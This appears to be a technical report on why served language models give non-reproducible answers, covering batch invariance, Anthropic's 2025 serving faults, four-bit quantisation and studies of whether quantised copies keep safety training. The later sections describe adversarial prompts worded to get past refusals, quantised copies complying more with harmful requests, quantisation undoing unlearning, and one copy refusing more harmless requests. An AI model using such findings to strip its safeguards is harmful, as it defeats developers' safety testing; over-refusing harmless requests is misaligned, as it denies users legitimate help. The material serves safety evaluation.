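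Xin and colleagues found even larger slowdowns for the built-in modes. Compared with normal operation, SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long, although the worst figures come from servers whose queues kept growing. Their system, Detent, keeps several fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and prevents the batch size from influencing which one the software picks. Its typical slowdown was 8% to 11%. The figures for the faster methods come from their developers, so independent tests might give less favourable results. But several groups have now achieved small slowdowns with different methods, so reproducible answers probably don't have to be slow.

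By 2026 the main serving programs offered reproducible answers as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that is off by default and has been tested on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At first vLLM supported it only on NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200 chips, but it now also runs on older NVIDIA chips and on some from AMD and Intel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels that DeepSeek built for both training and serving its model, and reports minimal overhead.

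DeepSeek's use of matching arithmetic in training points to a practical reason for accepting its drawbacks. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers, and another adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the two programs round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even though they hold the same weights. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, the average reward in an ordinary run fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps. With matching arithmetic, it stayed stable and reached 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and prevented it with either matching arithmetic or a statistical correction for the mismatch. The two results agree, though each comparison used only a few runs.

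### Different chips

Batch invariance makes answers repeatable on one setup but not across different types of chip, because the software may choose different kernels for each type and the chips' matrix units differ in their internal rounding. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared three NVIDIA chips (the A100, L40S and H100). They first tested LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores weights at 16 bits and calculates at 32. None of seven test multiplications gave the same bits on all three chips. The differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output, so they would only rarely change a token.

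Cooper and colleagues then fixed the order of addition and used only basic operations whose results an international standard defines to the last bit. All seven multiplications matched on all three chips, and the method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, but attention and some smaller operations could still differ between chips.

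The same experiments also found differences caused by the prompt rather than by arithmetic. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight compared answers to different prompts. This alone raised the share of prompts with different answers by up to 37.6 percentage points until the experimenters held the date constant.

A customer rarely knows which chips or batch sizes a provider uses, so any outside test of the model has to tolerate some numerical noise. It also has to distinguish that noise from real faults, which even the provider may find difficult.

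### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all three. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the serving system and denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

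The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Misrouting was less common on other companies' services, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

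The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault began with a rounding problem. Claude's software calculates token probabilities at 16 bits, but the TPU compiler, which translates the code for the chip, had switched some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic found this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, unaware that it had been masking another bug.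 A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Unlike ordinary rounding noise, these faults made answers worse. Yet Anthropic's routine benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token didn't necessarily lower a test score. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August,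 nobody immediately linked them to that day's change in how requests were distributed among servers.

The misrouting is the only fault for which Anthropic reports the share of requests or users affected, so the total number of people who got worse answers is unknown. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly slower. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use, because a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect requests sent to the wrong one.

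## Four-bit copies that score the same but answer differently

Rounding a model's weights to four bits changes almost every weight, whereas running the model on a different chip changes the last digits of its calculations but leaves the weights unchanged. The four-bit copy needs little more than a quarter of the original's memory and usually scores about as well on standard tests, but it answers some questions differently.

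### How four-bit rounding works

Four bits can represent sixteen values. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Quantisation software can cover that range with sixteen levels 0.1 apart and round each weight to the nearest one. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, which the file stores as the whole number 2. The inference software multiplies this by the step, 0.1, whenever it needs the weight.

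The error here is 0.034. No weight in the group can be off by more than half a step, or 0.05. If the weights are spread evenly between the levels, the standard deviation of the errors is the step divided by √12, or about 0.029.

The file must also store the step, usually as a 16-bit number. This adds half a bit per weight if 32 weights share a step, and an eighth of a bit if 128 do. Small groups are worth the extra space because the largest weight in a group determines the step for all the others. If the group above included a weight of −8, the levels would have to be 1 apart, and 0.234 would be rounded to 0.

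Tests of a small decision model in *Sirius-Tiamat* show how much the grouping matters. With a single step for each weight matrix, 4-bit rounding changed 76% of the model's decisions and cut its accuracy from 87% to 25%. It changed 9.6% of decisions with one step per row and 5.5% with one step per 32 weights, and accuracy stayed above 85% in both cases.

### What GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF add

Plain rounding, or round-to-nearest, handles each weight separately. GPTQ rounds some weights, then adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error, so that the layer's output stays close to the original's. To calculate these adjustments, it first runs sample text, known as calibration data, through the model and measures which inputs to a layer tend to rise and fall together.

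For example, two weights of 0.234 and 0.33 might have inputs that are always equal, so only their sum, 0.564, matters. Plain rounding gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. GPTQ rounds the 0.234 to 0.2, adds the missing 0.034 to the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.364 to 0.4. The sum is now 0.6, and the error has fallen from 0.064 to 0.036.

AWQ uses calibration data to find the channels that matter most to a layer's output. It scales their weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor when the model runs (tianpan.co, 2026, a personal blog). For example, doubling a weight of 0.234 gives 0.468, which rounds to 0.5. With the input halved, this has the same effect as a weight of 0.25, so the error is 0.016 instead of the 0.034 from rounding 0.234 directly. This works as long as the enlarged weights don't widen the range of their group.

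GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, can store a model at many sizes. In Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit build, most weights belong to groups of 32, each with its own step and lowest level. A group that runs from −0.2 to 0.7 needs steps of only 0.06, so 0.234 becomes 0.22. The format also rounds the steps and lowest levels to six bits, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. Some of the more sensitive matrices get about six bits per weight.

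Another method, NF4, spaces its sixteen levels unevenly, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) compares NF4 with plain rounding on eleven models, and NF4 preserved more of the original's decisions in every one.

Despite these differences, the methods tend to make large errors on the same text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion weights. The errors of the two methods in a pair had an average correlation of 0.82 across the same passages. Much of what makes a passage vulnerable must therefore come from the passage and the original model.

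### The first systematic count of flips

Developers used to judge a quantised model mainly by its accuracy. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues also compared individual answers. They applied six quantisation schemes, three with 8-bit weights and three with 4-bit weights, to chat models from the Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and Yi (6 and 34 billion) families. In their main comparison, on seven standard tests, every scheme stayed within about 2 points of the original's accuracy. Yet all the schemes except 8-bit GPTQ often flipped 5% or more of the answers, and the highest rate was 13.6%.

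If these figures also included changes from one wrong answer to another, they would be 19% higher on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 43% higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

Gains and losses are nearly equal, even though a right answer can change to any of several wrong ones and a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this balance to the original model's smaller margins on its wrong answers, which make those answers easier to change. On MMLU, the 70-billion-weight Llama's top answer led the runner-up by an average of 0.758 in probability when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

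Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, the copy changes 30 of the right answers, which all become wrong, and about 53 of the wrong ones. If half of those 53 become right, the copy gains about 26 correct answers, and its score falls by less than half a percentage point. Choosing at random among the other three options would correct only a third of the 53, but a model's second choice is right more often than its third or fourth.

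Quantisation flipped more answers on harder tests. The same 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, depending on the model, and 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test about everyday objects. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, two of the schemes flipped 12% to 30%.

On MMLU, flips and KL divergence put the compressed models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.981. Felicio later worked out that flips grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so a copy with four times the divergence has about twice as many flips. This follows if rounding shifts all the scores in proportion to some small number, because the margin then also moves in proportion to that number, while KL divergence grows with its square. The conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts. Total variation was a more reliable guide to the flip rate. Across the 802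 altered copies, the median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, so a total variation of 0.04 usually meant that about 4% of tokens changed.

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when accuracy is unchanged, because people mostly use chat models to write text. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-part conversations, GPT-4 gave lower marks to models with many flips. The test is small and has a single judge, so it can't settle how much quality a typical 4-bit copy loses.

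### Why close decisions flip

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's choice can change only if at least one option's score moves by at least half the original gap between the top two options, so small errors flip only close decisions.

Blagojevich and Sunderland report that four-bit copies of Clef-flash, one of the two sizes of Clef they tested, mostly changed answers that the original was less sure of. The original gave its answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions accounted for 90% of the changed answers in a Q4_K_M build and 86% in a build that used NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4. The NVFP4 build also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the original gave a probability of at least 0.9.

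The same holds for single tokens. According to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), the KL divergence between copy and original on a mathematics test correlated at 0.92 with the original's entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

A simple model turns this into numbers. Let m be the original's margin in score, and suppose that rounding adds a random error ε to it. The answer flips if m + ε is less than zero. Many small rounding errors contribute to ε, so it is natural to assume a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the same for every margin. Then

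P(flip) = P(ε < −m) = P(ε/σ < −m/σ) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If m is the lead of one fixed option over another, it can be negative, and by symmetry the formula becomes Φ(−|m|/σ). Only the margin measured in units of noise matters:

- At an exact tie, the flip probability is 50%.
- At half a noise unit, it is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.
- At two noise units, it is Φ(−2), or about 2.3%.

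If the margins are spread evenly near zero, about 98% of all flips should occur within two noise units.

*QuantiBias* (2026), which applies the same formula to biased answers and refusals, relates σ to the number of bits. Removing one bit doubles the quantisation step, which doubles σ. A decision that is 2σ from a tie at 5 bits is therefore 1σ from a tie at 4 bits, and its probability of flipping rises from 2.3% to about 16%.

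*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) checks the curve on two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in several positions of a text at once. It uses about 100,000 token choices from each model. Among near-ties, 47% flipped in LLaDA and 51% in Dream. Across all margins, the formula missed the observed flip rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points for LLaDA and 0.8 for Dream. But the experimenters fitted σ to these same flips, so this tests the shape of the curve and not whether σ can predict flips in advance.

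The flip rate also depends on the questions asked. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, a 4-bit build changed 4.3% of decisions on the kinds of item the model was trained for and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Margins were below 1 (in log-probability) on 4% of the familiar items and 59% of the benchmark questions. A company that tests a 4-bit copy only on easy, familiar requests will underestimate how often it differs from the original on unusual ones.

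Small margins also help explain which answer a copy gives when it differs from the original. When a close decision flips, the copy usually gives the original's second choice, which the original was already likely to give occasionally. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this pattern in agents that call software tools. The quantised agents mostly made the same mistakes as the original, but more often. Their pattern of errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the original's, and only 0.18% of the errors were new.

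### Reward models and model judges

The most thorough test of the noise formula uses reward models, which give each answer a single score. Developers use them to train chat models and to pick the best of several answers. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights with up to four kinds of 4-bit quantisation each, making 30 combinations. The main benchmark has 2,985 pairs of answers, and a model judges a pair correctly if it scores the better answer higher.

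Quantisation flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions on this benchmark for the six models in the main family. In the most striking case, a model with 1 billion weights scored 88.41% before quantisation and 88.38% after it, yet 119 decisions changed, with 60 becoming wrong and 59 becoming right.

Shewale and colleagues calculated σ as the standard deviation of the change in margin between original and copy, rather than fitting it to the flips. In each of the 30 combinations, 88.9% to 100% of the flips occurred within two noise units of a tie, close to the 98% that evenly spread margins would give. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%, and Shewale and colleagues do not explain the excess.

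The formula also helps explain why small models are more fragile. With NF4, the smallest model had 24.9% of its decisions within two noise units of a tie, and the 8-billion-weight model from the same series had 7.0%. Their flip rates on the main benchmark were 6.8% and 1.2%, respectively.

Shewale and colleagues then tried three ordinary language models as judges, asking each which of two answers, A or B, was better. The margin was the difference between the scores for "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of presentation. The formula predicted too few flips in two of six combinations. The worst case was a plain-rounded Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, which flipped 37.6% of its decisions, compared with a predicted 23.6%. Some judges flipped decisions that were three to five noise units from a tie. The formula gives a flip at three units a probability of about 0.1%, so a normal distribution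 with one fixed σ describes the error of these judges poorly.

Even for reward models, the formula is of limited practical use. It ranks decisions in the same order as the margin alone. Counting flips on 200 benchmark problems estimated how often a copy flips with an average error of 0.99 points, compared with 2.35 points when σ was calculated from those problems. The formula did better when the new problems were unlike the old ones, but so did a simpler curve fitted to the margins.

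The effect of the flips depends on the task. The 1-billion-weight model and its NF4 copy each chose the best of 64 solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems. They chose different solutions for half of the problems, partly because of ties, but their final answers differed on only 4.5%. Flips matter more when some of the solutions are deceptive. On problems with three persuasive wrong solutions and one right one, plain rounding made the four main-family models below 8 billion weights choose wrong solutions more often. Across them, 146 decisions became wrong and 54 became right. NF4 also turned more decisions wrong than right in that family, but it made the two models from the other family choose wrong solutions less often.

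More accurate rounding did not always mean fewer flips. For the 1-billion-weight model, GPTQ reproduced the original about three times as accurately as plain rounding but flipped more decisions, 9.2% against 7.0%. GPTQ minimises the error in each layer's output, regardless of which decisions are close.

### Do margins shrink?

The noise formula assumes that rounding pushes margins up as often as down. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose something different. According to the summary in *Sirius-Tiamat*, they argue that quantisation shrinks margins roughly in proportion, so that the new margin is

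m′ ≈ c·m + b

with c usually below one, and that this line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models.

Shrinkage alone can't flip a decision, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. But it makes margins smaller, so noise can flip them more easily. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested the line on its decision model and found an offset rather than shrinkage. At 4 bits, with one step size per 32 weights, the slope c was 1.01 and the offset b was −0.43, so margins of every size fell by about the same amount.

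With noise added, the flip probability is Φ(−(c·m + b)/σ) for a decision with margin m. The table shows what this gives for a 20% shrinkage and for an offset of half a noise unit, sizes chosen for illustration:

| Original margin, in noise units | Noise only | With 20% shrinkage | With an offset of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 34% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
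| 4 | 0.003% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

Near-ties are the best place to look for an offset, since shrinkage hardly affects them. The flip rates of 47% and 51% in the diffusion models are evidence against an offset at near-ties, as is Felicio's finding that margins at close decisions moved down 50.4% of the time across 372 altered copies.

Part of the offset in *Sirius-Tiamat* may come from how the study defines the margin. It subtracts the score of whichever rival is strongest after rounding, which may not be the original runner-up. On a question with twelve options, random errors will probably raise the score of at least one of the eleven rivals, so the margin tends to fall even if the errors have no overall direction. The study does not test this explanation.

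There is independent evidence that margins shrink, but not in every case. *HiFA4* (2026) describes a 4-bit method for the attention calculation and finds narrower margins even on questions that the original and both 4-bit versions answer correctly. Shewale and colleagues found that plain rounding shrank the margins of their smallest reward model by about 41%, with almost no offset. But adding shrinkage and an offset to the noise formula improved its predictions in only 17 of the 30 combinations, and made them worse in five of the eight that used plain rounding. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 at every bit width from 8 to 3.

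For that model, the line with its offset predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.3 points at every bit width. The prediction failed when the experimenters deleted layers instead of rounding weights. With the top four layers removed, the predicted flip rate was 7.6%, but the actual rate was only 0.4%. The noise around the line behaved much as *QuantiBias* predicts. Its standard deviation nearly doubled with each bit removed, from 0.43 at 6 bits to 0.74 at 5, 1.30 at 4 and 2.47 at 3.

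In most of these models, most flips happen because noise changes the answer when two options are nearly tied. Whether margins also shrink or fall seems to depend on the model and the rounding method, and nobody has yet shown how to predict this.

### One checkpoint through four converters

Two companies can quantise the same weights to the same number of bits and end up with different copies. To run a model on a phone or a particular chip, developers pass it through a converter, a program that rewrites it for that system and often quantises it. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) put five small public models through ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, following each converter's documented procedure. Four of the models classify images and one judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The quantised versions used 8 bits, so the flip rates don't carry over directly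 to 4-bit language models.

Rane compared each converted model's decisions with the original's on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. The 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit arithmetic changed no decisions. Converting ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to 8 bits with ONNX Runtime changed 4.07% of its decisions but lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Converting it with LiteRT changed 2.42%. In a typical case, the original gave a picture a probability of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel, and the LiteRT version classified it as a cocker spaniel.

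Even a single converter didn't always produce the same copy. These converters set the rounding range from a sample of calibration images, and Rane built each version twice, using a different sample of 256 images each time. The two ONNX Runtime versions of ResNet-50 disagreed on 3.44% of images, nearly as often as the converted model disagreed with the original. A published flip rate measured on one build may therefore not hold for another made with the same settings.

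Conversion to 8 bits badly damaged two of the image classifiers, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, which lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy. The ExecuTorch copy of EfficientNet differed from the original on 17% of decisions, while the TensorRT copy, made from the same weights, differed on 98%. When errors were this large, margins were less reliable for predicting which decisions would change.

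Rane also tried a way to find faulty copies that takes little compute. Before any conversion, Rane ran the original model on 2,000 training inputs and kept the 200 with the smallest margins as a probe set. A converted model failed the check if its decision differed from the original's on any of these inputs. The check caught all 40 image-model conversions and all six text-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test. It passed all 35 conversions that changed no decisions in that test.

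The check is more sensitive when it uses inputs on which the original model's decision was close. A copy that answers 0.5% of ordinary inputs differently from the original has about a 63% chance of differing on at least one of 200 random inputs. LiteRT's ResNet-50 differed on 51 of 200 close-decision probes, about five times as many as the 10 it changed among 200 random inputs. If the same ratio held for the copy that differs on 0.5% of ordinary inputs, 200 probes would have about a 99% chance of catching it. In Rane's test, random inputs caught 95% of the image conversions and 67% of the text conversions that should have failed.

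A rule that allows no changes would probably reject every 4-bit copy of a language model. Counting the changed probes is likely to be more useful, since it gave almost the same ranking of the image conversions as the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

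## Whether a four-bit copy keeps its safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Rounding a model's weights to four bits can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse, just as it can change the model's other decisions. If the changes in the two directions cancel out, as they nearly do for right and wrong answers, the four-bit copy refuses about as often as the original. If they don't, people who download the copy get a model whose safety behaviour differs from what the developer tested.

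Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights each (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B) with their quantised copies. Kaya gave each copy the same prompts as its original and used a larger language model to judge whether each reply complied with the prompt. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but recorded them in a private repository, not a public registry.

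### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya used 8-bit copies as the baseline for noise, because they predict ordinary text almost as well as the originals. In a test with 562 harmful requests, the 8-bit copies worded most replies differently from the originals, and the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model. But the changes nearly cancelled out, and no model's compliance rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. A single reply that changes from refusal to compliance is therefore no evidence that a copy is less safe.

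At four bits, the labels changed about twice as often, and in two cases the changes no longer cancelled out.

In one case, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of 400 adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The four-bit copy complied with just under 35%, a drop of 10.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 14.0). There were 54 prompts that only the original complied with and 13 that only the copy did. The 8-bit copy's drop of 1.3 points could be due to chance.

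In the other case, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and measured how often the model went on to produce harmful content. The original Qwen2.5-3B did so on 18.0% of the 562 requests, and the four-bit copy did so on 24.2%. Llama-3.2-3B showed no net shift in this setting, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift on the adversarial prompts. Qwen3-4B showed none in either setting.

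Llama's four-bit copy seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in the style of adversarial prompts, even when they are harmless, so its lower compliance doesn't mean that it is better at recognising harm. When Kaya gave it harmless requests in that style, it refused 15.2% of them, compared with 9.5% for the original. The two refused ordinary harmless requests about equally often. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, and it used only 210 requests.

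Kaya had already used 150 of the 562 harmful requests in a pilot run, but the results for that test also hold on the other 412. The 400 adversarial prompts were all new. On an earlier set of 200 adversarial prompts, Llama's compliance had fallen by 14.5 points and Qwen3-4B's had risen by 10.0. On the new set, Llama's fell by 10.3 points. Qwen3-4B's rose by 3.8, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. If Kaya had stopped after the first set, the paper would have reported three affected models instead of two.

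The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which model had written them, and estimated the shift at 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33. The judge's estimate was in the same direction but only 6.2 points. Much of the gap probably comes from replies that reached the 128-token limit, because the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it already contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The Llama result has no human labels, but a drop of 7.2 points also appeared when a second model judged whether the replies were unsafe.

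### Errors of the same size in other patterns

Refusal might be so delicate that any disturbance as large as four-bit rounding would shift it. Each model would then drift in its own direction, whatever the details of the rounding. Kaya tested this by adding other errors of the same size to the weights.

If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding errors, the four-bit copy has the weights W + E. A weight of 0.234 that rounds to 0.2 has an error of −0.034. Kaya built these variants, all stored at 16 bits:

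- In three shuffled versions, the errors within each group of 64 weights trade places. The group keeps the same set of errors, but they now belong to the wrong weights.
- In three random versions, normally distributed noise replaces the errors, scaled so that each row of weights changes by as much as it did under rounding.
- The mirrored version is W − E, so 0.234 becomes 0.268.
- The scaled versions add half or twice the real error, so 0.234 becomes 0.217 or 0.166.

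Kaya also stored the real W + E at 16 bits. This version reproduced both shifts closely, so they come from the changed weights and not from the way software runs a four-bit model. The table shows the change in compliance for each variant, in percentage points:

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
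| Half | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real four-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

A simple approximation explains the pattern. Let gᵢ be the amount by which the compliance rate responds to a small change in weight i. The total shift is then roughly

shift ≈ Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ

Shuffled and random errors have no systematic relation to the gᵢ, so the positive and negative terms tend to cancel, although a single draw can still move the rate either way. Mirroring the errors reverses the sign of every term and therefore of the sum, and doubling the errors doubles the sum. The measured shifts match these predictions fairly well.

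If the model drifted the same way under any disturbance, the mirrored error would shift it in the same direction as the real one. Averaging the two results isolates this drift, because any effect that reverses with the sign of the error cancels out. For Llama, the average is −3.3 points, up to a third of its shift. Half the difference between the two results is the part that reverses, which is −7.0 points for Llama and +4.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. Most of each shift therefore depends on which weights went up and which went down, not on how large the errors were.

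The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's three shuffled versions shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, about half the real shift on average, while its three random versions shifted by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. Some property of the error that shuffling preserves, such as which groups contain the largest errors, may contribute to the shift. Six draws are too few to show how often a random error would match the effect of the real one, and neither mirrored result is significant by itself.

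Other rounding methods produced different shifts, as would be expected if the pattern of errors matters. An AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same shift as the plain-rounded one (+4.8 points), but an AWQ copy of Llama had almost none (+1.0). A GPTQ copy of Llama complied 5.2 points less often than the original. Q4_K_M, the common llama.cpp build, caused no significant shift in either model, although it changed the labels on 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's prompts and 11.5% of Llama's. A plain-rounded copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the same average number of bits per weight as Q4_K_M shifted by 4.1 points.

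The usual quality checks would not have shown which copies had changed. Of the three models, Llama's ability to predict ordinary text fell the least at four bits, but its behaviour on adversarial prompts shifted the most. With half the real error, its prediction loss rose by only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little for a routine check to detect, yet it already complied 5.8 points less often.

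### A wider survey with larger drops

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested many more copies in less detail. The study covers 51 pairs of model and format, made from six models with 1 to 7 billion weights each. In ten of the pairs, answer quality held up while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The study measured quality with BERTScore, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference text.

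Seven of the ten were AWQ or GPTQ copies, though the study included only eleven such copies. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusals fell by 68 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so BERTScore may be a poor guide to the quality of these copies, even though a developer might check a score like it before releasing one.

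These drops are far above the noise. Kadadekar's 8-bit copies changed refusal by at most 2.6 points, according to the study's main judge, a 12-billion-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with that judge on 89.9%, and all ten cases remained. But no human checked the labels, and two language models can make the same mistakes. The figures also depend on how one counts refusals. By the judge's labels, the largest change in any GPTQ copy was 51 points, not 68, and for one copy of Mistral-7B the results from the judge and a set of keyword rules differed by 65 points.

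Kaya tested only three models and has human labels for one main test, but the author did all the labelling. Kadadekar tested six models with fewer prompts per copy. Its refusal percentages are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests about 220 prompts, so an 11-point drop would be 25 fewer refusals. Neither study tested a model above 7 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the four-bit copies of much larger models that companies serve to customers.

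Llama-3.2-3B appears in both studies, with conflicting results. Kadadekar found that its AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original. In Kaya's test, the AWQ copy barely changed and the GPTQ copy complied less. The studies used different prompts and different software to make the copies. If the pattern of errors determines the shift in behaviour, two AWQ programs could well produce copies that behave differently. Neither study tested the other's copies, so the cause of the conflict is unknown.

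The two studies had similar results for Q4_K_M. Refusal rates changed by no more than 2.7 points in any of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M copies, according to the judge's labels, and did not change significantly in either of Kaya's. This makes Q4_K_M the best-supported four-bit choice for small models, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies after combining the judge's labels with the other safety tests.

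Neither study found a way to identify the affected copies from their activations. Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. In Kadadekar's copies, this direction hardly changed, whether or not refusals had collapsed. Kaya found that rounding pushed both shifted models along it, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. Kadadekar had more success with the text of the refusals, because affected copies tended to begin them in more varied ways. Of the 45 copies, a score based on this and three similar features flagged all ten affected ones and cleared 23. Kadadekar tuned the score on the same copies, so it may do worse on new ones.

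English tests can also miss a loss of safety in other languages. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights with harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The rate of safe answers from a GPTQ copy of Qwen-2.5-7B was within 0.1 points of the original's in English, but 6.8 points lower in Korean and 9.1 points lower in Arabic. Some of the drop may come from a loss of language skill, because nonsensical answers did not count as safe.

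### How rounding can erase a small change

Safety training comes late in a model's development and usually changes the weights much less than the training before it. Rounding to four bits can erase these small changes. If safety training raises a weight from 0.234 to 0.241 and the four-bit levels are 0.1 apart, both values round to 0.2.

A change of 0.007 affects the rounded value only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two levels. If the weights are spread evenly, this happens to 7% of them (0.007 divided by 0.1), and the other 93% round to the same value as before. Eight bits allow 256 levels over the same range, about 0.006 apart, so the two weights round to different values, roughly 0.235 and 0.241.

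Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that quantisation can reverse much of the effect of unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. They made models forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantised them. With unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit quantisation. For one method tested on the novels, the figure rose from 13% to 89%.

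Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is typically 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B. Unlearning methods also include a penalty for damaging other knowledge, which keeps the weights close to their old values. Rounding the unlearned model therefore produces a model close to the one that rounding would have produced before unlearning.

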